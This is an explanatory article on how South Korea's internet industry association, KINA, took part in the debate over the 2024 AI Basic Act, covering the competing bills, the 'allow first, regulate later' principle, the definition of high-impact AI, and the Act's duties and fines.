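# The Korea Internet Corporations Association and the Making of Korea's AI Basic Act, 2023–2024

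## KINA and how an AI bill becomes law in Korea

The Korea Internet Corporations Association (KINA; in Korean 한국인터넷기업협회, or 인기협) is the trade body of South Korea's internet companies. In 2023 and 2024 it took part in the debate over the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The National Assembly, Korea's single-chamber parliament, passed the Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, or AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act supports the AI industry and imposes duties on companies, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry) enforces it. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), Korea was second to adopt a general AI statute, after the European Union.

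KINA dates from 2000. Its members include the search company Naver, Kakao (which runs the country's main messaging app), the online retailer Coupang, Google Korea, Meta and Netflix, according to The Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*. Park Sung-ho was already its chair in December 2021 (박 (2021), *디지털 생태계, 두 가지 이정표를 놓치지 말기를*) and still held the post in June 2026. English-language reports call the association K-Internet, KICA and sometimes KISA, which is also the usual abbreviation of a government agency.

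### Korean and foreign members

Many of these companies compete with one another. On 1 December 2023 KINA's board promoted Google Korea to vice-chair company, a rank whose holders take part in board resolutions. Google had held the rank from 2008 to 2013, when it gave it up amid a dispute over exporting Korean map data and friction with local firms. After its return, four of the eleven vice-chair companies were foreign: Google Korea, Netflix, Meta Korea and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Asia Business Daily's *Google Korea Returns as Vice Chairman Member of Korea Internet Corporations Association* reported that some in the market expected foreign firms to gain influence inside KINA, while others hoped Google would do more to support the domestic industry.

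KINA had not always sided with Google. In August 2021, when Google held no vice-chair seat, KINA and three other business groups wrote to lawmakers in support of a bill against Google's compulsory in-app payment system. Bu's *IT Industry Appeals to National Assembly Judiciary Committee* reports that the groups saw almost no risk of trade friction with the United States. In May 2023 KINA asked the government and parliament to stop work on 17 bills to regulate online platforms, arguing that Korean platforms were vulnerable to global Big Tech. MLex's *South Korea's major platforms call for halt on online platform bills* (2023) summarizes the statement. The request would have suited Google too, though only KINA's Korean members could credibly give that reason for it.

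Foreign companies now hold more than a third of the vice-chair seats, so arguments like those of 2021 are presumably harder to get through the board. Naver and Google can both sign a request for fewer duties, narrower definitions and more time, but they would find it harder to agree on asking for a law that favours Korean developers or weighs more heavily on companies based abroad. By February 2025 Park was warning lawmakers that competition rules for platforms might provoke American tariffs. The rules and the American president were different by then, but KINA's American members would welcome that argument.

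KINA may canvass its members before taking a position. It did so in August 2026 over an amendment that would subject online platforms to official surveys of their business practices, according to *플랫폼 업계 “상생협력법, 실태조사 겹규제” 우려…대응 고심* (변, 2026).

### How KINA lobbies

The most formal channel is testimony. On 25 February 2025 Park appeared as a witness before the National Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science and ICT Committee), which handles AI bills. Park wanted the Act's support measures to start first and its regulatory parts to follow after a grace period of two or three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*.

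KINA also holds seminars jointly with lawmakers, which gives it political sponsors and a venue in the parliamentary complex. Lee Jung-mun and Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party, Kim Jae-sub of the People Power Party and the National Assembly Research Service co-hosted its seminar on 30 June 2026. 정 (2026), in *인기협, 30일 '디지털 산업 입법 품질 혁신' 세미나 개최*, described the aim as a formal system for reviewing the effects of digital bills in advance and a shift to minimal, precisely targeted regulation. Cho had earlier sponsored one of the bills that went into the AI Basic Act.

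Both of these examples come from after the Act's passage, so they illustrate KINA's methods and say nothing about its part in the vote.

In January 2023 the association's research arm, the Digital Economy Research Institute, published a digest of its recent work, KINA's *2022 인터넷산업규제 백서 주요 내용 요약* (2023), which included a survey of 1,000 internet users and 64 people working in internet businesses. Of the users, 51.2% favoured government intervention in the industry, while nearly 60% of the industry respondents wanted less of it. Asked about clashes between established trades and new platforms, such as those over the ride-hailing service Tada, 65.8% of users said that if the government did step in, it should promote the new industry more than protect the old market. From this the institute concluded that the public and the industry agreed that government intervention should take the form of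 promotion.

The survey does not support so broad a conclusion, because its question offered a choice between new businesses and their older competitors. The choice in an AI law is closer to one between promoting an industry and protecting the people who use its services.

### The white paper and the case against hasty lawmaking

KINA's best-known publication is its yearly white paper on internet regulation. Park presented the fourth edition, for 2024, at a press conference on 23 April 2025. It covers the whole of the 21st National Assembly, which sat from mid-2020 to May 2024. Over those four years lawmakers proposed 492 bills to regulate the internet industry, and about eight in ten lapsed when the term ended. (An Assembly's unfinished bills die with it. A sponsor who still wants one has to table it again in the next.)

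KINA sees this as evidence that lawmakers propose too many bills with too little thought, a complaint that predates the white paper. According to Bu's *Are You Saying to Censor KakaoTalk Chats?*, KINA and two allied groups called an emergency press conference in May 2020, in the last weeks of the 20th Assembly, to stop what they saw as the hasty processing of contentious bills. Park said more bluntly in April 2025 that "regulation is not always the answer."

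KINA blames the low threshold for proposing a bill, which is ten members' signatures. Members had proposed 459 internet-regulation bills in the 21st Assembly by the end of 2023, and 288 of them had only ten or eleven signatures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Flying Proposals' Rampant*.

The other support for the argument is a yearly scoring exercise, in which a committee of outside experts marks new bills against a checklist. The 2022 checklist had 28 items under six headings: definitions, fit with the constitution, understanding of industry and technology, administrative convenience, overlap between ministries, and whether self-regulation would work instead. Each item earns zero, one or two points, and a bill's score is the average over the items that apply to it. The 150 bills scored that year averaged 0.57 out of 2, and the 139 scored the following year averaged 20 out of 100,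 or 0.4 on the older scale. Five of those 139 bills dealt with AI, and the experts singled out AI as one of the fields where bills defined their terms badly.

Most members' bills fail in Korea, whatever their subject. 윤 (2024), in *규제 입법영향평가 제도 도입*, a paper for a free-market think tank, counted 22,637 in the 21st Assembly, of which 2,357 passed. KINA has a better comparison, which is that by the end of 2023 the Assembly had dealt with 16.3% of internet-regulation bills, against 30.7% of all bills. But a bill can lapse because it is badly written, because the Assembly runs out of time, or because somebody fights it. KINA was itself fighting some of these bills, including the 17 on platforms in 2023, and any that then expired were counted as further evidence of careless lawmaking.

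The checklist also leans towards the companies. Separate items cover whether a bill harms their capacity to innovate, whether it limits their autonomy and whether its burden on them is reasonable. A single item covers both the rule's effectiveness and whether an alternative would intrude less on basic rights, so a bill could protect users well and still score poorly.

KINA's remedy is an impact assessment before the Assembly acts on a bill. It was asking for one in January 2023 and made the same request the theme of the 2026 seminar. 변 (2026) reported in *디지털산업 법안 평가하니 고작 26점…전문가들 “규제 실증 강화해야”* that the digital bills of the 22nd Assembly had by then scored 26.1 out of 100.

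### The route of a bill

An AI bill goes first to the Science and ICT Committee, which can hold a public hearing before it starts work on the text. The 22nd Assembly held its first hearing on AI legislation in September 2024. Companies' views reached it from more than one source. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) reported that Bae Kyung-hoon of LG's AI research institute asked for a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could refine later. His request could fairly be described as an industry view, but it was not a statement by KINA.

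When several members have introduced bills on one subject, the committee can write a single alternative and discard the originals. Official statistics record the originals as discarded but reflected in an alternative. This is the normal way for a member's bill to succeed. According to KINA, of the bills concerning three of the main internet statutes in the 20th Assembly, 1.1% passed in their own right and 27.2% were reflected in a committee alternative.

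The AI Basic Act began as 19 bills, which the Science and ICT Committee merged into a single consolidated bill in November 2024. Members of the ruling People Power Party had sponsored five of them, opposition members had sponsored twelve, and two had sponsors from both sides. Shin & Kim's list shows that all 19 dated from the 22nd Assembly, which began in mid-2024. Earlier bills had already lapsed, although Lee (2025), in *South Korea’s Evolving AI Regulations*, writes of 19 bills merged over four years.

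The best time for a lobby to act is probably when the bills are merged. All the competing wordings are under consideration, a definition or a duty can be dropped without a vote against it, and whatever remains is much harder to remove later. Bills also lapse when the term ends, so an opponent can try to delay a bill until then, while a group that wants a law has good reason to settle sooner.

A bill goes from the subject committee to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks its wording and its fit with other statutes. KINA addressed its 2021 letter on in-app payments to members of this committee. The Science and ICT Committee had already approved that year's amendment on the issue, so its supporters now had to get it through the remaining stages. After the Legislation and Judiciary Committee's review, the full Assembly votes on a bill. If it passes, it goes to the government,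 and the president has 15 days to return it to the Assembly.

Lobbying continues after a bill passes, because a Korean act often leaves important details to an enforcement decree, a set of binding government rules. The Science Ministry drafts the decree for AI, and companies can object to the draft, as KINA has done before. In September 2020 the ministry released a decree requiring large online services, including Netflix, Google, Naver and Kakao, to keep their services stable. Bu reported in *Netflix Claims to Stop Free Riding, but Backlash from Naver and Kakao?* that the association protested.

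The AI Basic Act left plenty of time for this second round. On the day of the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced a one-year grace period before the Act would apply. BSA, which represents software companies worldwide, was still sending the ministry comments on the draft decree on 22 December 2025, a month before the Act took effect. It had already sent a paper that October (BSA, *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)*, 2025).

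### Promotion or duties

Hardly anyone in this debate opposed having an AI law. Companies had reason to want one because ministries were each pursuing separate AI policies without a common standard. People disagreed about what the law should mainly do. A promotion-first law supports the industry, for instance with research money, training data and data centres, and places few binding duties on companies. A duty-based law requires companies to prevent harm from AI and penalises them if they fail. In September 2024 The Korea Times placed the People Power Party nearer the first model and the Democratic Party nearer the second. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, argued that the law would need effective enforcement to succeed.

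The dispute in 2023 centred on the principle "allow first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제), the strongest form of the promotion-first idea. Under this principle, companies may develop and sell AI without prior approval, and the state adds limits only once harm has appeared or looks likely.

The other side wanted firm rules for sensitive uses. Earlier bills called these high-risk AI. The Act calls them high-impact AI and defines them as systems in listed fields, such as health care, hiring and loan screening, that may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The duties apply to AI business operators, which are companies that develop and provide AI or offer products or services that use it. This includes a firm that builds another company's model into its own app.

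Article 40 of the Act also lets the Science Ministry conduct fact-finding investigations, in which officials can demand documents and inspect a company's premises. KINA was likely to dislike this power. In its 2022 scoring of internet bills, the lowest mark, 0.37 out of 2, was for how they handled official demands for information.

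## The 21st Assembly's bills and "allow first, regulate later", 2023 to May 2024

"Allow first, regulate later" was government policy for three years before a bill proposed to make it law. Oh Byoung-il, president of the Korean digital-rights group Jinbonet, traces it to the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of 17 December 2019. Oh was writing for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network that includes Jinbonet. The national strategy treated AI mainly as a way to develop the economy and relied on companies to regulate themselves under an ethical code. The Science Ministry issued its code in December 2020 and added a voluntary checklist and a guide for developers in February 2022, according to Shin & Kim.

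Yoon Doo-hyun's bill 18726, of 7 December 2022, became the bill that carried the principle of "allow first, regulate later". On 13 February, BSA (2023) wrote to the Science and ICT Committee and the ministry that it expected Yoon's text to form the basis of a merged bill, then in final review. The merged bill, the *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, cleared the committee the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert. It had probably passed only the subcommittee that reviews bills, since the Assembly was still debating the text many months later.

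### The merged bill

The merged bill stated the principle of "allow first, regulate later", so companies would not have needed prior approval. It also provided for a national AI plan, an AI committee to guide development and ethical principles.

The exception to the principle was AI used in "high-risk areas", the forerunner of the later Act's high-impact AI. Under Article 2 of Yoon's bill, a system was high-risk if it both belonged to a listed category and threatened to seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list covered energy and drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear safety, the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests, and decisions such as hiring and loan screening. The government could add more categories by decree. BSA wanted the second condition narrowed to a risk of direct and substantial harm. It argued, for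 example, that software that calculates wages should not become high-risk just because an energy company uses it.

Article 26 let a company ask the science minister whether its system was high-risk. The minister had to answer and could take advice from an expert committee. But asking was voluntary, so a company could decide on its own that its product was not high-risk.

Article 27 required companies offering high-risk AI to tell users in advance that the product relied on it, for instance on a website or in the manual. They also had to take measures to make the system trustworthy, a duty Shin & Kim listed in June 2023. BSA had discussed such measures in February only as a possible part of the final text, so the committee probably added them when it merged the bills.

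Yoon's text was vague about which businesses had which duties. An "AI business operator" was anyone doing business related to the AI industry, and a "user" was anyone who received an AI product or service. A bank that bought a loan-scoring model could therefore be an operator that had to give notice or a user entitled to receive it. BSA asked for separate definitions of developers and of the businesses that deploy their systems, arguing that a developer often cannot know what its customers will do with a model.

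In the APC article, Oh complained that the bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedies for people harmed by it. The claim about obligations is overstated, since the bill contained two duties. The criticism about penalties is better, because a company that ignored the notice requirement would have broken the law without facing a fine under it.

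### The rival bills

The AI liability bill, no. 2120353, followed on 28 February 2023. It was stricter about high-risk AI but also adopted "allow first, regulate later". Under its Article 17, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), anyone could develop or use AI, and the government was to restrict it if it harmed, or was likely to harm, people's lives, bodies or property. A law could therefore combine the principle with heavy duties, as long as the principle ruled out only prior approval.

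Developers of high-risk AI would have had to assess risks to life and physical safety, document each stage of development, keep records for tracing results, provide for human supervision and strengthen cybersecurity. They would also have had to explain how their algorithms worked, without disclosing trade secrets. Businesses using the systems would have had to monitor them continuously and warn people of serious risks.

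The bill also gave rights to people affected by an AI service. They could demand an explanation, object to the service or refuse it, and ask for data to check whether the system had disadvantaged them. If the company refused to hand over the data, a government committee could order it to do so within seven days. A company that breached its duties was liable for the resulting damage, but it could avoid or reduce that liability by proving, among other things, that it had not acted deliberately or negligently. The bill did not impose fines on operators, but for someone rejected by an automated hiring system, the shift in the burden of proof might have mattered more than a fine.

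The liability bill's weak point was its definition of high-risk AI. Its long list of high-risk fields included immigration and asylum decisions, but a system counted only if a presidential decree also named it. A reluctant government could therefore have ensured that the bill's strictest chapter applied to almost no systems. Yoon's list would have applied from the start.

A separate bill on AI accountability and regulation was also one of the stricter proposals. Most of the other bills from early 2023 dealt with a single use of AI. Shin & Kim listed a bill of 14 February that would have made providers of AI recommendation services report to the Korea Communications Commission, and three that would have made employers tell job applicants when they used AI in hiring. A bill of 22 May would have required labels on content made with AI. None of these bills depended on a general AI law, and several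 would have put duties on KINA's members even if the merged bill had passed as written.

### What KINA said

There is no known public statement by KINA from February 2023 to May 2024 on the merged bill, its rivals or the allow-first principle, nor any known demand about AI legislation for the April 2024 election. KINA may still have commented, because a trade body can write to a committee or meet officials without leaving much of a public record. The surviving evidence consists of events and white papers on related subjects.

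On 14 March 2023, a month after the merged bill was approved, KINA held the 84th session of its Good Internet Club, on ChatGPT, at its offices. The speakers came from Seoul National University, Yonsei University, KAIST (a science and technology university) and Naver Cloud. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Era, Government Must Step Up to Bridge the Digital Divide* reported their concern that a gap in living standards would open between people who could use AI and those who could not. That is a call for more government help for the public rather than more constraints on companies.

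On 28 June, KINA and a Korea University law and policy centre hosted a seminar closer to the dispute, on opening and sharing data in the age of very large AI models. According to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Competing Globally in AI, European-Style Regulations Not Suitable*, the experts agreed unanimously that regulation was an obstacle. They contrasted EU data laws, which they saw as encouraging competition, with Korean ones, which stress the rights of the people whose data companies use. Because the event had an industry host, their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general thought. The seminar shows which arguments KINA was willing to give a platform, but because it was about data law, we can only guess from it what KINA's position on the AI bills was.

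KINA probably also co-hosted a forum on trustworthy AI governance on 7 July with Jinbonet, the bill's most persistent critic. The *Republic of Korea IGF Report 2023* (2023), from the Korean internet governance forum (KrIGF), lists an "Internet Enterprise Association" and a "Progressive Network Center" among the hosts. These look like literal translations of KINA's and Jinbonet's Korean names.

The white papers are in KINA's own words, but they cover bills in general. In the January 2023 summary by KINA (한국인터넷기업협회), the lowest-scoring of the six headings was whether self-regulation could replace legislation. The average score was 0.49 out of 2, and 53 of the 148 bills marked on this heading got zero. KINA's research institute complained that lawmakers were still not considering self-regulation after the new government had taken it up. This is close to the allow-first principle, though self-regulation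 concerns who writes the rules rather than when the state steps in. The scoring also stopped at October 2022, before Yoon's bill existed.

The next edition covered November 2022 to October 2023, when both Yoon's bill and the liability bill appeared. The self-regulation score was now 15.7 out of 100. The Asia Business Daily reported that the experts criticized AI bills for poor definitions. Its report didn't say whether they meant Yoon's bill or the liability bill, and the criticism could apply to either.

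KINA did comment on other legislation in these months. In May 2023, for example, it asked for 17 platform bills to be halted. Its members may have been more worried about the platform bills, and the merged AI bill contained little for them to oppose. BSA's detailed letter cannot substitute for a statement from KINA, because BSA's member list does not include Naver, Kakao, Google or Meta.

### The dispute over the principle

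The best argument for "allow first, regulate later" is that if a developer cannot predict how customers will use a model, an official asked to approve it before release is unlikely to do better. Prior approval would also delay low-risk products such as translation tools along with riskier ones such as hiring tools, and the delay would hurt small companies most.

On 23 June 2023, Ko Hak-soo, chair of the Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, argued that regulators should set core principles for AI and adapt them to each situation, because AI takes so many forms across so many industries. Ko also wanted rules graded by risk, and expected companies to take precautions both before and after harm occurred. Because the technology was uncertain, Ko favoured flexible duties rather than waiting for problems to appear.

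Supporters also appealed to foreign competition. Shin & Kim described a view that laws centred on regulation could threaten Korea's "AI sovereignty" while the United States and China were ahead. Oh reports that industry, sympathetic experts and conservative media went further, arguing that the EU was regulating AI because it had fallen behind. Naver and Kakao were building their own very large models, and public opinion favoured them.

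This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the principle gave Korean developers no advantage over foreign ones in Korea. Yoon's definition of an AI business operator did not distinguish between Korean and foreign companies, so a light law would have freed Google in Korea as much as Naver. The principle could lower costs at home, which helps a company with little money for lawyers, but a Korean company selling in Europe would still have had to meet European rules.

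On 24 May 2021, well before the bill, 120 civil society organisations called for an AI law with national supervision, transparency, public participation, risk assessment and control, and redress for people harmed. A company can meet requirements like these without seeking approval to launch a product. Much of the argument for "allow first, regulate later" was against prior approval, so it largely did not address these demands. The disagreement was over whether companies should have to check for risks before anyone had been harmed.

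Oh's strongest reason for saying yes was that the harm may otherwise stay hidden. Public institutions and companies had adopted AI in recruitment, partly in response to hiring scandals and remote work. Oh wrote in the APC article that institutions had not properly checked these systems and had no data on their performance. They were not required to test for biased data or keep records that would let someone trace a fault. Under those conditions, a rejected applicant would have great trouble proving discrimination, so a state that waited for proof before acting could wait indefinitely.

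Korea's record of acting after harm occurred was mixed. The chatbot Lee Luda, launched in December 2020, produced hateful remarks about women, disabled people and other groups. The privacy regulator punished its developer for breaking data-protection law, but the penalty did not address the hateful remarks. The Fair Trade Commission fined Naver in 2020 for manipulating its shopping search, and Kakao in February 2023 for favouring its own cabs in its taxi-dispatch algorithm. The authorities could therefore act against AI, even at the largest companies, but only where an existing law applied. By Oh's account, Kakao had already used its dominance to take over the taxi market by the time it was fined.

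The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, sided with the critics. In May 2022 it had published guidelines meant to prevent AI from causing rights violations and discrimination, and in July 2023 it issued a decision opposing the allow-first principle in the merged bill. The commission had official authority that Jinbonet lacked, but its position was not wholly separate from Jinbonet's, because Jinbonet activists had taken part in the research behind the guidelines.

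### ChatGPT and the end of the term

The merged bill passed its first legislative stage less than three months after ChatGPT's public release. Two weeks later, the liability bill's statement of reasons cited the service's growth to a million users in five days, then discussed privacy, discrimination and security. By June, a law journal had published *생성형 AI의 개발 및 이용에 관한 규제의 필요성* (양, 2023), which argued that chat services built on large language models needed regulation.

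Generative AI made it harder to treat harm as a distant possibility, and it also changed other governments' policies. In late 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, the United States issued an executive order on AI and the EU agreed on its AI Act, so a Korean law with real duties would no longer have been an outlier.

The government's position changed less than the debate did. It presented a Digital Bill of Rights in September 2023, and Park, Chae and Mok, in *South Korea*, still described it as preferring self-regulation for AI, while noting that its stance was evolving. By December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Leading Global AI Norms*, a vice science minister was calling for a balance between American-style self-regulation and strong European rules, so that Korea could take its chances to innovate without endangering people or society. This was noticeably more cautious than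 "allow first", but it committed the government to very little, and there is no sign that the bill's sponsors abandoned that principle.

The opposition kept its majority in the general election of April 2024. *22대 총선결과에 따른 규제분야 정책방향* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Hwawoo, noted this result and reported that agreement on regulating AI was spreading internationally. The merged bill had not passed when the Assembly's term ended in May, and it lapsed along with the competing bills.

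Digital-rights groups critical of it had spent 2023 drafting their own AI bill and had taken comments on the draft at a forum on 22 November. Oh expected the 21st Assembly to run out of time, and the groups planned to take their draft to the next one.

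## The 22nd Assembly's bills and the definition of high-impact AI, June to December 2024

Members of the 22nd Assembly, which began on 30 May 2024, proposed AI bills much faster than their predecessors had. Nine bills had lapsed when the previous Assembly's four-year term ended, according to the law firm Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), and members of the new Assembly had proposed 11 by 28 October. They proposed eight more in the four weeks before the Science and ICT Committee merged all the new bills on 26 November.

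The most detailed comparison of the first 11 bills comes from their critics. On 31 October, the lawyers' group Minbyun (민변), Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy submitted an opinion that went through the bills clause by clause.

The groups counted only two of the 11 bills that still contained "allow first, regulate later". Kim Seong-won of the ruling People Power Party introduced one and Kim Woo-young of the opposition introduced the other, so support for the principle did not follow party lines. The groups also wrote that lawmakers had deleted the clause during the 21st Assembly because civil society objected to it. If so, the clause was already gone before the 2023 merged bill lapsed, and the two Kims were trying to restore it.

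### The competing bills

Most of the bills resembled the one from Jung Jeom-sig of the People Power Party. It listed the fields in which AI counted as high-risk, including health care, hiring, transport and decisions about public services, and let the government add more by decree. It required companies in those fields to manage risks, keep documents, protect users, provide human supervision and explain the AI's results as far as was technically possible. Seven other bills, most of them from the opposition, had similar lists and duties.

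Kim Seong-won's bill had a shorter list that omitted transport and public services, leaving roughly the same fields as Yoon Doo-hyun's 2022 bill. It also included "allow first, regulate later" in Article 11, and was the closest of the new bills to the one that had just lapsed.

Kim Woo-young's bill combined the principle with Jung's longer list. It also separated providers, who develop AI, from operators, who use it in their own work, a distinction the four groups welcomed. Companies with high-risk general-purpose models would have had to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. (A general-purpose model is one that can serve many different uses, like the model behind ChatGPT.)

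A new AI liability bill from Hwang Hee of the opposition contained the strictest duties and closely followed the 2023 AI liability bill. Of the 11 bills, only this one gave users of high-risk AI rights like those in the 2023 bill, and its list of high-risk fields included criminal prosecution. The groups listed the 2023 bill, but not this one, among those in which they found "allow first, regulate later".

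Kwon Chil-seung, also of the opposition, proposed the only bill that would have banned some kinds of AI. It left the government to decide which kinds to ban and which to treat as high-risk, so neither companies nor their critics could have known from the bill what it covered.

None of the 11 bills would have penalised a company for neglecting its duties on high-risk AI. Kwon's bill penalised the use of banned AI, and most of the others had penalties only for offences such as leaking official secrets. In three bills, including Kim Woo-young's, the science minister could recommend that a company comply. The fines in the final Act must therefore have come from one of the eight later bills or from the committee's own drafting, and the text became stricter on this point in its last weeks.

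### The September hearing

Speakers at the committee's hearing in September mostly favoured a short law. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted it to contain only basic principles for all sectors, with separate rules for each field. The Korea Times reported that many participants agreed, partly because they feared further delay would hurt Korea's competitiveness. Choi Min-hee, the Democratic Party member who chaired the committee, asked for a single merged bill and later sponsored one of the 19 bills.

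There is no evidence that KINA spoke. The Korea Times named Choi Kyung-jin, Bae Kyung-hoon of LG and Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, but nobody from KINA. The association may still have attended, since a news report is not a full list of witnesses. Park did not testify to the committee until February 2025, after the Act had passed.

### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

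The term "high-impact AI" came from Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee and a member of the opposition Rebuilding Korea Party. Lee explained it to reporters two days after the committee vote, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. An AI law usually deals with the companies that build a service and the people who use it. Lee worried that this left out people affected by a service they never use, such as a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model.

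Lee Hae-min described the difference between "high-impact" and "high-risk" as philosophical and said that the two terms covered much the same fields. The example also fits the Act poorly, because voice models are not on its list of high-impact fields and the celebrity's complaint would be about how the company trained the model. The Act defines "affected persons", but Jinbonet's president, Oh Byoung-il, pointed out in an article for APC that it gives them no specific rights or remedies.

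The new term was not a concession to companies either. The definition that the Assembly passed kept the two conditions in Yoon's bill, a possible serious effect on people and use in a listed field, and it lengthened the list. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the list in full:

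- supplying energy
- producing drinking water
- providing health care and running health-care systems
- developing and using medical devices, including digital ones
- managing nuclear materials and facilities safely
- analysing biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
- judging or evaluating people in ways that greatly affect their rights and obligations, such as in hiring and lending
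- operating vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- making public-sector decisions that affect people, such as whether they qualify for a service or must pay for it
- assessing pupils from early childhood to secondary school
- any other field with a major effect on life, physical safety or basic rights that the government adds by presidential decree

Yoon's bill did not include the entries for transport, public services and schools. The last item on the list lets the government extend the law to new fields without another vote in the Assembly, so a company's product that is outside the law today could come under it later. Lee Hae-min defended the item as leaving room for uses of AI that nobody could yet imagine.

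Even so, the list omits much of what KINA's members sell, including web search, messaging, online shopping and video streaming. A taxi-dispatch system might count as transport, though, and a hiring tool clearly would be included. The rules on generative AI, which apply in every field, probably covered more of these companies' products.

### The duties and the fines

The Assembly amended the Act on 31 December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the changes included a new definition of training data and a new name for the national AI committee. The duties described here are those in the December 2024 text.

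Article 31, on transparency, requires a company whose product uses high-impact or generative AI to tell users so in advance. The company must also label anything that generative AI has produced. If the result is hard to distinguish from reality, as with a deepfake, the company must make clear to users that AI produced it.

Under Article 33, a company must check beforehand whether its AI is high-impact, and it can ask the science minister to confirm its conclusion. Yoon's bill allowed a company to ask the minister but did not require it to check. The company still makes the first judgment, which matters because the most demanding duties apply only to high-impact AI.

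Those duties are in Article 34. The company must have a plan for managing risks, a way of explaining the system (including an overview of its training data) and a plan for protecting users. People must supervise the system, and the company must keep documents showing what it has done to make the system safe and reliable. The national AI committee can add measures. Most of this was already in Jung's bill.

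Article 35, on impact assessment, is weaker. According to Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024), a company using high-impact AI in its products only has to "endeavor" to assess the effects on people's basic rights in advance. State bodies must favour products that have been assessed, so a company that sells to the government has a commercial reason to do an assessment. Lee Hoon-ki's opposition bill had already contained a similar duty to try. The four civil society groups had asked for a compulsory assessment, at least for high-risk AI, as the National Human Rights Commission recommended.

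Two other duties depend on thresholds that the Act left to a decree. Article 32 applies to companies whose AI systems were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the minister. Article 36 requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in Korea. Among KINA's members, only the foreign companies could fall under this duty.

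Article 40 lets the Science Ministry open a fact-finding investigation when it finds or suspects a breach, or receives a report or complaint about one, so a competitor's complaint could be enough. According to Shin & Kim, the power covers the labelling of AI output, the safety of large models and the duties on high-impact AI. It does not cover the requirement to tell users in advance that a product uses AI.

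The maximum fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, then about $21,000. It applies to three offences:

- failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a representative in Korea, if the company is foreign and large enough to need one
- disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach, which the ministry issues after an investigation

A company with no plan for managing the risks of its hiring software would therefore pay nothing at first. The ministry could fine it only after investigating, issuing an order and finding that the company had ignored it. For Naver or Google, 30 million won is trivial, and an order to stop would probably cost far more than the fine. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for banned uses of AI.

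None of these duties requires a company to get approval before it releases a product, so companies kept the main practical benefit of "allow first, regulate later". However, they must now take precautions before any harm has appeared, which the principle would not have required. The Act has no article on the principle, judging by the titles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025).

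### Vague to both sides

The four groups and the companies made some of the same complaints about definitions, but they wanted opposite remedies. In their October opinion, the four groups argued that most bills defined AI so broadly that old-fashioned translation software would count as AI. They preferred the OECD's definition, which covers systems that infer from their input how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. The Act kept the broad definition of AI but added a definition of "AI system" close to the OECD's, and it defines high-impact AI as a kind of AI system.

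Most of the bills also confused businesses with users, as Yoon's text had. The groups gave the example of a hospital that bought diagnostic software. If the hospital was the user, the patient might have no protection. Like three of the 11 bills, the Act separates companies that develop AI from those that use it in their products, but by the groups' reasoning this does not settle whether the hospital is a business or a user.

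The groups saw vague duties and missing penalties as one problem, since a state can hardly punish a company for breaking a vague rule. They wanted developers to keep logs, check their training data and give clear information to the businesses using their systems. Those businesses would have had to monitor the systems, report accidents and explain decisions to the people affected. The groups also asked for bans on the most dangerous uses and for a regulator independent of the Science Ministry, which they thought cared mainly about the industry.

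The ministry replied that AI was still at an early stage in Korea and that penalties needed social consensus. The groups responded by citing an industrial robot that mistook a worker for a box and crushed him to death in November 2023. They also cited Kookmin Bank, which dismissed 240 call-centre workers in December 2023 after introducing an AI service. The robot case supports their argument better, because risk checks might have prevented the worker's death, but none of the duties they listed would have saved the jobs at the bank.

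On 3 December, 박성규 of the news site My Daily reported the companies' complaints, quoting several unnamed people in the industry. One said that companies could not tell whether their services counted as high-impact, and that the law should specify the types and sizes of models it covered. Others objected to the cost of labelling AI output, particularly for small firms, and feared that a separate bill from the Korea Communications Commission would regulate the same products again. These companies wanted precise limits so that they could stay outside them, unlike the groups, which had asked for precise duties that the state could enforce.

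My Daily did not name KINA among its sources, and KINA seems to have said nothing in public about the AI bills between June 2024 and the vote, even about a narrow definition and light duties, the two things it might most have been expected to ask for. The complaints from unnamed sources are close to what KINA said later, and some of the people quoted may have worked for its members, but the complaints are not evidence of KINA's position. KINA's earliest known comment on the Act is a paper of 31 December, five days after the vote, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*.

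### The votes during the martial-law crisis

The committee had approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). My Daily expected the Legislation and Judiciary Committee to consider the bill on 9 December and the full Assembly to vote the next day. But on the day My Daily's report appeared, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. He soon withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December.

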